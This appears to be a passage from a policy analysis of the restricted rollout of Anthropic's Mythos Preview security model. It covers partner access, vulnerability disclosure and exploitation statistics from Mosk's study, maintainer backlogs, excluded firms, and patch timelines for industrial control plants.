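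How far Mythos Preview was ahead of other models depends on the test. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model writes working exploits, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 40.7 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 21.4 (reported in Mosk, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, 2026). But Eclipse Foundation's *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence* (2026) points out that AISI found GPT-5.5 at a similar level less than three weeks after its first report on Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions sceptics who noted that the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe. This is weak evidence that an unrestricted model would be safe, because the public version of GPT-5.5 limits high-risk hacking requests.

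### Who received it

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. IBM announced in May that it had joined. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in the power and water sectors (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

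Independent researchers did not get the model. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not get it either, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

OpenAI gives the public a version of its models that restricts risky hacking requests, and gives vetted security professionals a less restricted one. In September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. It said it would limit the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced requests.

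Anthropic moved towards a similar arrangement. On 2 June it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. About a week later it released Claude Fable 5, a "safeguarded" version of Mythos, to the public. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) reports that the US government then applied export controls and Anthropic disabled customers' access. CX Today's *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* reports that the government lifted the controls at the end of June.

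Graded access reaches far more defenders than a list of partners can, but it protects people only as long as the refusals hold.

### Firms with access and firms without

Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, measured the effect of early access by comparing the twelve launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms that could not get the model. He counted the vulnerabilities made public for each firm each month from October 2025 to September 2026, six months before the launch and six months after. If the two groups' counts would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate, any difference in growth is the effect of access.

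The partners' disclosures rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more vulnerabilities per firm per month on top of an earlier average of 29. High-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as the kinds that AI tools find easily. The partners' own staff found about 4 vulnerabilities a month per firm before the launch and 32 afterwards.

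Mosk thinks partners were not simply publishing a backlog of old reports, because the median time between reserving a catalogue number and publishing the vulnerability fell from 75 days to 22.

The effect seems real, but its size is uncertain for several reasons:

- The Chinese firms are an awkward comparison. Five of them, including the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the group's vulnerabilities. The organisation that catalogues many Chinese flaws also issued far fewer numbers from May to July, only 18 in July compared with 172 in April, which would exaggerate the partners' relative rise.
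- Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the partners' disclosures rose by only about 40 per cent. That comparison stops at the end of May, before any of the 26 could have joined through the June expansion.
- Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone outside the barred countries could buy, came out in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from that month, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell to about 63 per cent, with another 57 per cent dating from February. The February figure may include some use of Mythos Preview, since many partners had it for several weeks before the launch.

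Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries slowed repairs, even though people still have to check, fix and test each one. The partners took no longer than other vendors to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it reports each flaw to a vendor. The estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributors, whose security teams did not have the model, still shipped fixes for the partners' flaws in a median of one day. However, both measures leave out flaws that vendors had neither fixed nor disclosed, and any backlog would build up among those.

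Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for a vulnerability in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 per cent fewer vulnerabilities in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China, relative to the change among researchers without that background. They were no less likely to be active. Park and Park's model predicts something similar, because its hackers prefer targets where they face less competition.

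The change per person was small. For researchers who had mostly worked on the partners' code, the decline was about one vulnerability there every two years, and part of it may have begun before the launch. Outside reports to the partners still roughly tripled overall, mostly because of people who had no credits in 2024. If some experienced researchers turned to industrial software, plants may have gained, but Mosk does not break the results down by industry.

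### Fewer attacks, or more vulnerabilities to count?

Before the launch, attackers used about 1.4 per cent of the partners' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of vulnerabilities attackers used did not change, as the partners published about 6.5 a month that were used within three months, both before and after the launch.

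If that number stays the same while disclosures double, the share halves even though attackers behave exactly as before. Adding up Mosk's monthly figures for the individual partners gives this picture:

| Period | Partners' disclosures per month | Share used if attackers use 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to March 2026 | About 340 | 1.9% |
| April and May 2026 | About 675 | 1.0% |
| June to September 2026 | About 1,900 | 0.3% |

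The last row is hypothetical because Mosk's count of exploited vulnerabilities includes only those published through May. On these figures, the share would fall by half in the first two months and by more than four fifths afterwards. The reported fall of two thirds is between these, so the extra disclosures could explain all of it.

Mosk agrees. He attributes the lower share to dilution and reads the decline as "suggestive rather than established", partly because only thirteen firms have access. He also explains why the sharp fall in the share of zero-days proves little. Many zero-days become public because somebody notices an attack, while flaws that companies find by scanning their own code have usually not been exploited. Finding many more flaws by scanning therefore lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

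The number of zero-days should also have fallen if partners were finding flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, but it did not. Six months is too short to detect a change, though, because the partners have only about four zero-days a month and, before the launch, attackers had probably developed most of those they used in 2026.

The study can support the more modest claim that attackers did not rush to use the additional vulnerabilities. This matters because the honeypot and Symantec studies had linked publication to more attacks. A widely used system for predicting exploitation also rated the new vulnerabilities as just as dangerous as the old ones, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. But Mosk's three-month count can rule out a doubling of attacks but not smaller increases, and his one-month count cannot rule out even a doubling. Both counts cover vulnerabilities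 published in the first two months, before the largest increase.

Mosk goes a little further, concluding that access let defenders remove hidden flaws before attackers used them. Removing a flaw benefits users only if attackers would otherwise have found it. Neither Mosk nor the earlier studies could determine the fraction of flaws for which this is true, *p*. A head start could be worth more than past attacks suggest, because *p* should rise as attackers get better models.

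### More reports than maintainers can handle

Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and AI can find flaws faster than they can fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

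In June the Atlantic Council counted 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, or about 6 per cent. Anthropic had argued in May that most reports were still within the usual 90-day period for preparing a fix, and that it was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released quietly. Both points are fair, but Anthropic thought the low number also reflected an overloaded system.

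A flaw that stays secret while it awaits a patch leaves users no worse off than before anyone found it. But a list of unpatched flaws can be stolen, as happened to F5. The longer the list and the slower the repairs, the more likely someone is to steal it or find the same flaws with another model.

Large companies also have backlogs. After one month, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. From June to September, the thirteen firms in Mosk's study published about 1,560 more vulnerabilities a month than before the launch. At that rate, they would need more than six months to publish 10,000, even if every extra disclosure came from those Anthropic and its partners had found.

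Money and staff for repairs would help more than further discoveries. At the launch, Anthropic promised $4 million for open-source security organisations, compared with $100 million in usage credits. Seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had contributed $12.5 million in March to help maintainers deal with vulnerability reports. Companies can repair their own code much faster. Anthropic said that customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model.

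Outsiders also have trouble checking the results, which rest largely on Anthropic's own count. The Atlantic Council found that Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of the 1,611 entries on its public list. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but the Atlantic Council suggests that the company could publish anonymous totals, such as the types of flaw, what they cost to find and how quickly maintainers respond, without helping attackers.

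### The firms and countries left out

Anthropic chooses the partners, who decide how to use the model. In May the Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, believed it was the only participant based in the European Union. The June expansion included more countries, but Anthropic did not publish the new partners' names.

Exclusion affects manufacturers more than users. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, customers in China can install the same update as customers in America. But Chinese manufacturers could not use the model on their own products, and people outside China use Chinese routers and cameras too. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control, except that a private company set it. An excluded government might reasonably respond by building its own model, which it would have no obligation to share with Western defenders.

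Giving everybody access at once would have given it to attackers too. Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need tools of this kind, so a list of about 200 can only be temporary.

The Eclipse Foundation's findings are somewhat reassuring for organisations without access to Mythos Preview. After using the model for a month, the foundation concluded that the procedures around it, including how people choose targets and check results, mattered at least as much as the model. Researchers can reuse those procedures with cheaper models that anyone can buy. Mosk's estimate that part of the rise began in February, with a public model, is consistent with this.

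### How long the head start lasts

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. AISI had already found GPT-5.5 comparable on its own tests. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, and a lag of that length starting in April would end between August and November 2026.

A developer can give defenders another head start by restricting its next model too, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. But attackers then have the previous generation, and each new model helps defenders only if they fix what it finds before the next one spreads. Operators can seldom fix industrial equipment that quickly.

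### A plant that patches once a year

The utility that runs the pumping station can benefit from Mythos without having access to it. The maker of its PLCs could use the model to find a flaw and send the utility a fix. But the utility installs updates only at its annual shutdown.

Suppose the maker needs one month to find a flaw and about 100 days to fix it, roughly the typical time in Mosk's data for flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported. If plants' shutdowns are spread evenly over the year, this is the share of plants that would install the fix before attackers had a comparable model:

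| When the maker gets the model | Attackers catch up after 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the launch in April | 0% | 23% | 64% |
| In mid-September | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The table probably makes industrial equipment look better off than it is, because makers and plants need longer to test its updates. It also assumes that attackers would find the flaw as soon as they had the model, which they might not.

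The second row has a real example. None of the named launch partners specialises in industrial controllers. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) quoted an unnamed source as saying that the people choosing the first participants "weren't thinking in those terms". American Water, a large utility, was among the organisations that met White House cyber officials to discuss Mythos. The controller maker Rockwell Automation announced on 15 September, more than five months after the launch, that it had joined and was using Mythos 5. Anthropic has not named most participants, so some controller makers may have had access earlier.

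Dragos and Nozomi Networks, both industrial security companies, also joined. Dragos is using the model to search its own monitoring software for vulnerabilities, and noted that most AI tools for finding them had been built for ordinary IT systems. The public therefore still knows little about how well Mythos finds flaws in PLC firmware.

Plants may have gained sooner from fixes to their Windows workstations and Cisco network equipment, because Microsoft and Cisco were launch partners. But a plant that patches once a year also falls further behind. Microsoft disclosed about 100 flaws a month before the launch and about 590 a month from June to September. At those rates, the yearly total would rise from about 1,200 to about 7,100, although a plant uses only a few of the Microsoft products affected. The backlog is dangerous because Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and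 Windows into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council.

Plants can isolate a vulnerable controller before the shutdown. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) argues that the only timeline a control system's owner controls is how long the system stays exposed to the internet.

A head start was also irrelevant to one of the year's main campaigns against American plants, because anyone could reach the targeted controllers online. From March 2026, hackers linked to Iran disrupted water, energy and government sites by connecting to these Rockwell controllers. Jacobs reports in *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure* that the hackers used Rockwell's own engineering software and no zero-days. Censys found more than 5,200 Rockwell controllers exposed online, about three quarters of them in the United States.
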